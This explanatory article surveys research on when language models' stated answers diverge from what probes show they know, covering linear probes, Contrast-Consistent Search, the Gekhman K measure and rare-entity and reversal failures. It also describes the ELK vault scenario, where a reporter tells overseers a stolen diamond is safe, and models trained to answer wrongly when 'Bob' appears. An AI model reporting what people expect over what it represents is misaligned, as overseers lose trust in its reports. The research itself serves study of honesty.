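# Which questions make a language model's answers diverge from what it knows

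## Stated answers and latent knowledge

A language model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though other evidence shows that it holds the right one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) gives an example. When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a language model put a high probability on "yes". (Sting is a musician who sang in a band called the Police.) A simple classifier that used only the model's internal activations picked "no".

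The stated answer is what the model outputs, in this case "yes". Latent knowledge is information that some named test, other than the stated answer, shows the model holds. In the Sting case, the test is the classifier. The two diverge when the stated answer is wrong but such a test shows latent knowledge on the question. Researchers have looked for divergence in questions that ask about obscure people, reverse a familiar fact, or invite a popular misconception, and in conversations where the user has already given an opinion.

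Saying that a model "knows" Sting is not a policeman means only that it passed a particular test for that fact, and a different test may give a different result. Passing does not show that the model believes anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dictionary and animal tracks in the snow both carry information about the world, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. The paper also argues that a model could acquire beliefs if its later training rewarded truthfulness. Whether models have beliefs therefore remains an open question, but the measurements do not depend on the answer. Divergence does not imply an intention to deceive, either. Liu and colleagues use the label "deception" for cases where output and classifier confidently disagree, but they state that they claim no such intention. They also found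 few of these cases in most of their data.

### From question to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which revises them. GPT2-XL, one of the two models Liu and colleagues studied, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per vector. A hidden state is the vector at one token position in one layer.

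Inside each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to that token's vector. This is how information about "Sting" or "police" reaches the end of the question, where the answer starts. A small network in the same layer then transforms each vector separately.

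After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT2-XL). A token's probability is *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. Only the differences between logits matter, so if "Yes" has a logit of 3 and "No" has a logit of 1, "Yes" is about 7.4 times as likely. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

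For a yes-or-no question, one step can determine the answer. Longer answers are similar, since the first token of a name rules out most other names and the rest has to continue from it. The stated answer can diverge from the model's internal information during the readout, the later computation that turns that information into an answer. A hidden state in a middle layer may separate true statements from false ones quite well while the final scores still favour the wrong word, since the architecture doesn't force the two to match.

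Training also matters. A base model has been through only the first stage, in which developers train it to predict how a very large body of text continues. Hofweber and colleagues stress that success at this stage means predicting the text well, whether or not the text is true. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, usually with the help of people who write example answers or pick the better of two outputs. The Llama 2 chat models used nearly 30,000 example answers and 3 million preference judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025).

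### Ways to look inside

The classifier in the Sting example was a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect the model's hidden states on many statements they already know to be true or false. Without changing the model, they fit one weight for each number in the hidden-state vector so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. They then test the probe on statements not used in the fitting. If it classifies them accurately, the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

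The logit lens needs no fitting. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and uses the model's own final step to convert that state into word scores. The scores give a rough view of which words the model is leaning towards at that depth.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state causally affects a model's output. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If copying one vector changes the answer from "yes" to "no", that vector carried something the answer depended on.

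Many of the results are given as an AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 scores a random true statement higher than a random false one nine times in ten. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

One correct reading by a probe proves very little, because a probe with no information is right half the time on yes-or-no questions. Evidence of divergence has to come from rates over many questions, so the Sting case is only an illustration.

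### Absent, out of reach or overridden

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact, because it has the fact but the question fails to retrieve it, or because the fact is available but something else in the prompt or the training overrides it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between absent knowledge and failed retrieval with the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may be able to name the club when given the band but not the band when given the club. A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases. Calderon and colleagues separated them by giving models the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears and checking whether they could complete it. On that test, GPT-5 and Gemini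 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer without thinking (generating text to themselves first). Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the share of absent facts could well be higher for facts from other sources.

The clearest example of an override is artificial. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. Linear probes, especially on middle layers, usually still gave the right answer when "Bob" was there. Training had installed the override, so its presence was certain, which it isn't in an ordinary model. Another way to check for an override is to remove the suspected cause. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) first presses a false answer on the model, for instance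 by insisting that its correct reply was wrong, and later asks the original question again in a fresh context. If the right answer comes back, the pressure had not erased the model's knowledge.

The Sting case is harder to classify. If the probe is reliable, the fact was present in the model. But the probe result doesn't show whether the question failed to retrieve the fact or the association with the word "police" overrode it, and in practice the two are often hard to distinguish.

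This distinction matters when deciding how far to trust a model's reports. If the fact is absent, rewording the question won't produce it, and the user needs another source. If retrieval failed, different wording or letting the model think first may be enough. An override is harder to correct because its cause may be in the conversation itself. Repeating the question there can then produce the same wrong answer each time, which the user could mistake for confirmation. The remedies for developers also differ. Calderon and colleagues recommend more data or larger models for missing facts, and changes in post-training for facts that the model has stored but cannot recall.

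### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The question comes from research on how to supervise AI systems that may hold information their supervisors lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a story about a vault to set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

A vault holds a diamond, and an AI system operates its defences. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that end with the diamond in place. But some plans end with a fake diamond, or with a tampered camera that still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering, even though the people watching see a diamond.

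The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions from the predictor's internal state, on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms, so it reports that the diamond is gone, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so it reports that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers on the simple cases, so training doesn't favour the translator, and if the people labelling the cases ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better.

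The authors hoped for significant progress within a year. Early in 2022 the centre ran a contest for solutions, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, along with counterexamples to the main families of ideas. No general solution has appeared since. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that training with feedback that depends only on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee that the system is honest, even when all the feedback is correct. Such training might still produce an honest system, but the theorem is a good reason to examine what happens inside a model as well as what it outputs.

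Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no formal definition of knowledge, and relied on cases too clear to dispute. Experiments cannot rely on such cases, so each needs a named test of knowledge. Experiments also mostly use questions whose answers people can check, since otherwise nobody could score them. A question about Sting's profession therefore stands in for one about the diamond, and how well it does so is open to question.

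### Reading answers without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) studied this problem experimentally in existing models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that ordinary training can teach a model to output falsehoods, because a model can learn misconceptions from human text and is rewarded for answers that look right to human raters. An ordinary probe is also limited by the people who label its training data, so Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that needed no labels.

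Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the hidden state for each version. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from every "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word stands at the end. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and the method adjusts the probe to make this quantity small, on average over all the questions:

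[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 for both gives 1.45. The formula doesn't include whether a statement is true. Instead, the method assumes that few other features of a text reverse so neatly between a statement and its negation. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so for their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two readings scored better.

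"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a probe, fitted to hidden states without labels, on 6 models and 10 datasets. Excluding T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' zero-shot answers, given without worked examples in the prompt, averaged 67.2 percent after a correction for any general lean towards one of the two answers. The gain varied by model: accuracy rose from 58.8 to 71.5 percent for T5 but fell by about two points for RoBERTa. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7 percent, so the hidden states held considerably more information than the unlabelled probe extracted. Most of the datasets asked about a text in the prompt, such as whether a review was positive, so "knowledge" here covers much besides stored facts.

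Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting a model that imitates its context to keep answering wrongly. This didn't mislead most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the probe on its hidden states went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The false answers seem to have overridden what the model knew. However, a footnote reports that a prefix of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered accuracy rather than the false answers. The probe's accuracy also held up only on hidden states from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. On those from the decoder, which produces the answer, it fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

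The models were small and old by present standards, and the method has successors. Wen and colleagues, including Burns, had a base model label a dataset itself by searching for labels that were consistent and easy to predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and on judging solutions to school mathematics problems, further training on those labels worked as well as training on the true ones. The approach failed completely when the "right" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, which no model could have guessed.

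A harder problem is that truth may not be the most prominent feature of the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the 2022 method and several later ones could sort true political statements from false ones. Most detected the statements' political leaning instead.

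## How the gap between answer and knowledge is measured

How much divergence researchers find depends largely on how they test for latent knowledge, because every such test can pick up things other than knowledge of the fact.

### Queries against probes

The Sting example comes from a comparison on two models that are now historical, GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Liu and colleagues gave them two-way questions from three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions drawn from search queries, SciQ contains science exam questions (cut down here to the right answer and one wrong one), and CREAK contains short factual claims to judge true or false. For the query, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers. For the probe, they trained a linear classifier on hidden states from the last layer, using labelled examples from the same dataset. The probe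 was more accurate every time, though by very different margins (figures in percent):

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, query | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, query | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

On CREAK, querying GPT-J did no better than guessing, while the probe reached 71 percent. The gap suggests latent knowledge, but an average doesn't show what happened on individual questions, so Liu and colleagues compared the two methods' confidence question by question and sorted the disagreements. In both "confabulation" and "deception", the query gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The probe has low confidence in the first case and gives the right answer with high confidence in the second. In "heterogeneity", the two methods do well on different subsets of the questions, so the probe can score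 higher simply because its subset is larger.

Only "deception" describes a model that holds the right answer but outputs another. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. CREAK had a significant number of them, but it also had many probe errors. A weighted average of the two methods' probabilities beat the probe in four of the six comparisons and raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6 to 90.5 percent, so the output carried some information that the probe missed.

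Most of the disagreement between the probes and the queries came from differences in calibration. A method is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. The probes were close to this. The queries were reasonably calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on the other two datasets, where they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. On many of those questions, the probe's confidence was near 50 percent. The probe counted as right even if it only slightly favored the correct answer, which is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

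The probes had an obvious reason to be better calibrated, since they had trained on many examples of the task while the queries gave the model none. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on true question-answer pairs and queried it again. It was now 6.9 percent more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 percent more accurate on CREAK, while the probe was still 1.7 percent more accurate on BoolQ. In a talk about the work, Casper added that Liu and colleagues had seen the same pattern with probes trained for consistency, without labels. They had also used only one prompt template per experiment, and thought that better prompts would probably change the results substantially, especially on CREAK. The 20-point gap on CREAK may therefore have been due as much to a poor question format as to what GPT-J knew.

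### Ranking every candidate answer

True-or-false tests have another weakness. A classifier may reject a wrong answer because the hidden state reflects uncertainty, and a model can be uncertain about "BMW" without having any idea what the right answer is. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared all the candidate answers to the same question. Their measure, K, is the fraction of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score:

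K = (number of pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (number of all pairs)

Here S(q, a) is any score that uses the model to rate answer a to question q. K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and a random order gives about 0.5. K works like an AUROC computed within a single question. The full definition also averages over rewordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording of each question.

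K can be computed from any score, so it puts outputs and internal states on the same scale. Gekhman and colleagues tried three scores based on output probabilities. The first, P(a|q), is the probability that the model generates answer a when given question q, computed by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so the second score uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For the third, P(True), they show the model the question and a proposed answer in a separate prompt and ask whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "correct" relative to "incorrect".

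A model can be better at judging answers than at producing them. *RankAlign* (2025) calls this the generator-validator gap and measures it by how closely the model's scores for generating answers agree with its scores for judging them, over a range of answers. It also counts as divergence if the model fails to give an answer favoured by P(True), the probability it assigns to an answer being true. This can be detected without looking inside the model.

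The fourth score comes from a linear probe applied to the hidden state after the question and the proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal score gives a significantly higher K than every score based on output probabilities.

Researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and each had a single clear answer that was hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to every question and had another language model grade them. For 64 percent of questions, the sample did not include the reference answer, so they added it by hand.

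The probe gave the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 14 percent for Llama, 48 percent for Mistral and 57 percent for Gemma. These are relative gaps, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent. A smaller run on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, gave a gap of 12.5 percent. That is close to Llama's, although Llama is a quarter of the size, so the results don't show whether the gap shrinks with scale.

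P(True) was the best output score throughout, which explains why Llama's gap was so small. Llama's probe had a much larger lead over the other two output scores. How much hidden knowledge a model appears to have therefore depends heavily on how well it handles the follow-up question used for P(True).

### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. For Gemma there were six candidate answers, two correct and four incorrect, which makes eight pairs. They received these scores:

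| Candidate | P(a\|q) | Per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma was very likely to give the incorrect answer "BMW". P(a|q) ranks "Volvo" above the three other incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The per-token version ranks "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three incorrect answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, which gives a K of 1.

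The probe's highest probability was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so it would have rejected all six candidates if used as a true-or-false classifier with a cut-off of 0.5. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the candidates. A random order would put the two correct candidates on top one time in fifteen, so a perfect K on one question means little, and the evidence comes from averages across questions.

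Gemma produced "Volvo" at least once in its 1,000 tries, but for 56 percent of the questions, none of a model's 1,000 answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe still ranked it above every incorrect one in 9 percent of the questions. The figure was 7.2 percent when counting only cases where the model's probability of generating the correct answer was below 1 percent. Some of these successes will be luck, particularly where there were few incorrect answers to beat. The rest are the most extreme divergence in the study, because the model would almost never give the right answer if asked again.

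Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve the model's stated answers. Taking the most likely token at each step gave 21.2 percent accuracy on average. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the one with the highest probe score gave 23.7 percent, a relative gain of 12 percent. Choosing by P(a|q) instead gave 22.3 percent. If the samples had always included the correct answer, the probe would have reached 32.0 percent. They do not report this result for P(True), so it is unclear how much of the gain required access to hidden states.

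Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least accuracy from this re-ranking, one point compared with more than three for Llama. A large gap in K doesn't mean that re-ranking will fix many wrong answers, because K depends on the order of all the candidates, while re-ranking only needs a correct answer to come first. Suppose a question has two correct and three incorrect candidates. If one correct answer comes first and the other last, K is only 3/6, but re-ranking succeeds. If an incorrect answer comes first and both correct ones come next, K is 4/6, but re-ranking fails.

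### Trained probes and untrained queries

Liu and colleagues had objected that a probe is trained and a query isn't. In a later study, Gekhman and colleagues addressed part of this objection. Their probe could have learned facts from its training data, so they trained it on 2,000 other questions, with no entities that appeared in the test. They also trained classifiers on the text of the same questions and answers, without the deeper hidden states. On a balanced test, these classifiers scored about 50 percent, which is chance, while the probe scored 64 percent, so the probe's advantage must have come from the model's hidden states. Ranking answers within a question also avoids one form of bad calibration, because the order stays the same if P(True) is too high by the same amount for every candidate.

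The probe still learned from labelled examples what a correct answer looks like in the hidden states, whereas P(True) had one prompt and no examples. The study has no counterpart to Liu and colleagues' retrained GPT2-XL. The definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to outperform every possible output score, but the experiments covered only three output scores. Calderon and colleagues, including Gekhman, have since suggested that the right prompt may bring out facts that seem accessible only to a probe.

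A newer experiment shows how much an untrained query can miss for a trivial reason. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, judge whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "YES" every time and so scored 50 percent, while a probe, tested on forms of argument absent from its training, reached an AUROC of 0.964. But the model's logit for "YES" minus its logit for "NO", which takes no training to compute, already separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887.

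Valid conclusions tended to get larger margins. But every margin was above zero, the point at which the answer switches from "NO" to "YES", so the model always answered "YES". Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off to a value fitted on other forms of argument, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.980 for the margin and 0.989 for the probe, so probing the hidden states added very little.

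Comparing the probe with the margin can distinguish three kinds of failure. If the margin ranks answers well but the stated answers are poor, the cut-off is in the wrong place, and output probabilities are enough to fix it. If the probe ranks well but the margin doesn't, the information is hidden from the output, and recovering it requires access to the model's internals. If both rank poorly, the probe has detected no information to recover. GPT-J's near-chance accuracy on CREAK fits the first two cases equally well, because accuracy alone doesn't show how well the margin ranked the answers.

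This doesn't overturn the results on Volvos and spouses. Villuri and colleagues used synthetic logic problems with the premises in the prompt, so their main test involved no recall of stored facts, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues found a gap in ranking, which changing the cut-off can't close. Their work is good evidence that hidden states contain factual information that asking for P(True) once, without examples, doesn't bring out. It is still unknown whether a few examples or a better prompt would bring it out, and the 40 percent is best taken as the gap between a trained probe and three untrained scores.

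### What else a probe can pick up

A probe may respond to surface features of an answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features such as length and format predicted correctness better than hidden states did for the 4-billion-parameter model (an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking). This was because most of the bad answers were fragments. Surface features are unlikely to explain the results in the study of short factual answers, where predictions from text alone were at chance level.

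Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for a probe's success. Many probes use only the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained such probes for three models and found that another model's hidden states often predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. The models were right or wrong together on roughly 80 percent of factual questions, so a probe could do well by learning which questions are hard for all of them. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own states predicted its success about 5 percent better for facts and no better for mathematics. K avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question.

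A probe's results also depend on the labels used to train it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares a probe trained to find the correct option with one trained to find the option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice more than 90 percent of the time, so the same hidden states held both answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which the right word can be decoded partway through the model but the model outputs a different one. A signal that looks like truth may also be only familiarity. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something stored, and that errors from strong associations look much like correct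 recall.

One way to check a measure is to try it on facts the model can't have learned. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMOS* with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about text in that data and about events after the models' release. For the 32-billion-parameter model, probe scores were 71 to 78 percent on facts in the data and about 51 percent on the later events. When asked whether its own answers were right, the model was correct 80 to 84 percent of the time for facts in the data and 53 to 55 percent for the later events. Both measures fell to around chance on the later events. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers kept only later events that all their models had failed to name in open-ended questions.

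Ye and colleagues report that, for entities that appeared just once in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model had a probe score of 84 percent and answered 54 percent of the questions correctly. The probe score measures how well the hidden states separate correct answers from incorrect ones, not the share of questions the model gets right, so subtracting one figure from the other does not give a divergence rate of 30 percent. They also warn that the absolute values of their measures are not directly comparable.

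### Splitting the error rate

If a model gets a question right, either it has stored the fact and recalled it, or it has reached the answer without having stored the fact. As probabilities:

P(correct) = P(encoded) × P(recalled | encoded) + P(not encoded) × P(correct | not encoded)

The last term covers guesses and inferences. Calderon and colleagues found that models answered reliably, without thinking, about a fact they had not encoded in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases. For open questions answered without thinking, it is therefore reasonable to drop that term:

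P(correct) ≈ P(encoded) × P(recalled | encoded)

The approximation is less accurate when a model can easily guess the answer. On a single yes-or-no question, a model that has stored nothing is still right half the time. Calderon and colleagues filtered out most lucky guesses by counting a fact as known only if the model usually gave the right answer to each of four questions about it. Thinking also makes the dropped term larger, because a model can sometimes work out a fact that it has not stored. "Recalled" covers everything between storage and the stated answer, so a user's opinion that overrides a stored fact lowers the second factor just as a failed retrieval does.

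Subtracting both sides from 1 splits the error rate into two parts:

error rate ≈ [1 − P(encoded)] + P(encoded) × [1 − P(recalled | encoded)]

A model's error rate is the sum of ignorance, where the model hasn't stored the fact, and recall failure, where it has stored the fact but doesn't produce it. If encoding is the test of what a model knows, only recall failure counts as divergence. Three hypothetical models could each get 40 percent of questions wrong for different reasons. The first has stored 60 percent of the facts and recalls them all, so its divergence is zero. The second has stored all the facts and recalls 60 percent, so all of its errors are divergence. The third has stored 75 percent and recalls four-fifths of those, so 25 points of its error rate are ignorance and 15 are divergence.

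The same ambiguity affects comparisons between kinds of question. If a model does worse on questions about obscure people than famous ones, it may have stored fewer facts about the obscure people, or it may have stored the facts and failed to recall them. Telling these apart takes a separate test of encoding, such as the text completion that Calderon and colleagues used. But when two prompts ask about the same fact, for instance with and without a user's opinion, P(encoded) is the same for both, so any difference in accuracy must come from recall unless the change of prompt also affects guessing.

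## Rare entities and reversed questions

Language models answer questions about obscure people and places less accurately than questions about famous ones. They also struggle when a question reverses a familiar fact, for instance by giving a parent's name and asking for the famous child. Newer tests suggest that the largest models have stored most of these facts but fail to recall them. Researchers had at first attributed both weaknesses to missing knowledge.

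### The older explanation

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model, got 25 percent of questions right when there were about ten such documents and over 55 percent when there were about ten thousand.

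People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions weren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which suggests that the documents helped cause the correct answers. They also extended BLOOM's trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, almost six million times BLOOM's size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

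Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities whose popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, varies widely. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters answered 16 percent correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 only 19 percent. Larger models improved mainly on popular entities. Some correct answers were probably guesses, because a person's name often suggests their country.

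Both teams treated accuracy as a measure of what the models had memorised, but frequent mentions could make a fact easier to recall as well as more likely to be stored. Even the retraining experiment can't separate these effects, since a model trained on fewer documents may lack the fact or may only have more trouble recalling it. *Co-LMLM* (2026) repeats the older account that models have difficulty capturing rare knowledge, while *From Storage to Access* (2026) describes a field that increasingly treats factual questions as a problem of access.

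Reversed questions have a similar history. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The results for the largest GPT-3 model were (accuracy in percent):

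| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the models had learned a fact with the name before the description and were then given only the description, they gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the set. A badly placed cut-off therefore can't explain the failure. The models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so a lack of logical ability can't explain it either.

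Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It named the child for only 33 percent of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries was enough. Since GPT-4 had supplied every pair itself, its answers for the other two-thirds diverged from what it knew, as measured by the parent question. GPT-4's post-training may have discouraged it from identifying private individuals, but base models from the Llama-1 family had the same difficulty.

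*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traces failures on reversed questions to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items in a text collection are very common and most are rare. A fact mentioned only a few times may appear in only one order, however large the collection. Training models on text in both normal and reversed word order, with names kept intact, greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

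### Testing facts as well as questions

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, that tests storage separately. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test encoding by giving the model the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name. Four closed-book questions, asked without the text, test knowledge. Two of these are direct questions asking for the bassist, and the other two are reverse questions asking for the band. Each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one in everyday language. The last four questions repeat the closed-book ones with four answer options.

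The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking. They collected eight answers to each question, about 4.5 million in total, and had another model mark them. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Vague answers and refusals don't count, though they were reportedly uncommon. A model *encodes* a fact if, without thinking, g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, each of which supplies helpful context. It *knows* the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions, which cover both wordings and both directions.

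These definitions sort facts into five profiles. For five of the models, the percentages were:

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure even with thinking: encoded, not known | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
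| Inference without encoding: not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure: not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly and 11 to 12 percent even with thinking. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 87 percent of the facts it still couldn't recall with thinking. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but had encoded fewer facts and recalled fewer of those.

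In the Gemma3 family, size seems to have helped with both storing facts and recalling them. Direct recall rose from 6 percent of encoded facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 24, 37 and 47 percent in the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, and encoding reached its ceiling first. Calderon and colleagues, who reported these figures, conclude however that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. The share of all facts lost to recall failure did rise with size, but largely because the small models had encoded so few facts.

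### Where rare facts are lost

To see how rarity affects each stage, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of facts that it had both stored and could recall:

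popular: 0.995 × 0.846 = 84.2 percent

rare: 0.945 × 0.633 = 59.8 percent

The difference is about 24 points. If encoding alone dropped to the level for rare facts, the result would be 0.945 × 0.846, or 79.9 percent, a loss of about 4 points. Lowering recall as well removes the other 20. Taking the two steps in the opposite order changes the split only slightly, to 21 points for recall and 3 for encoding.

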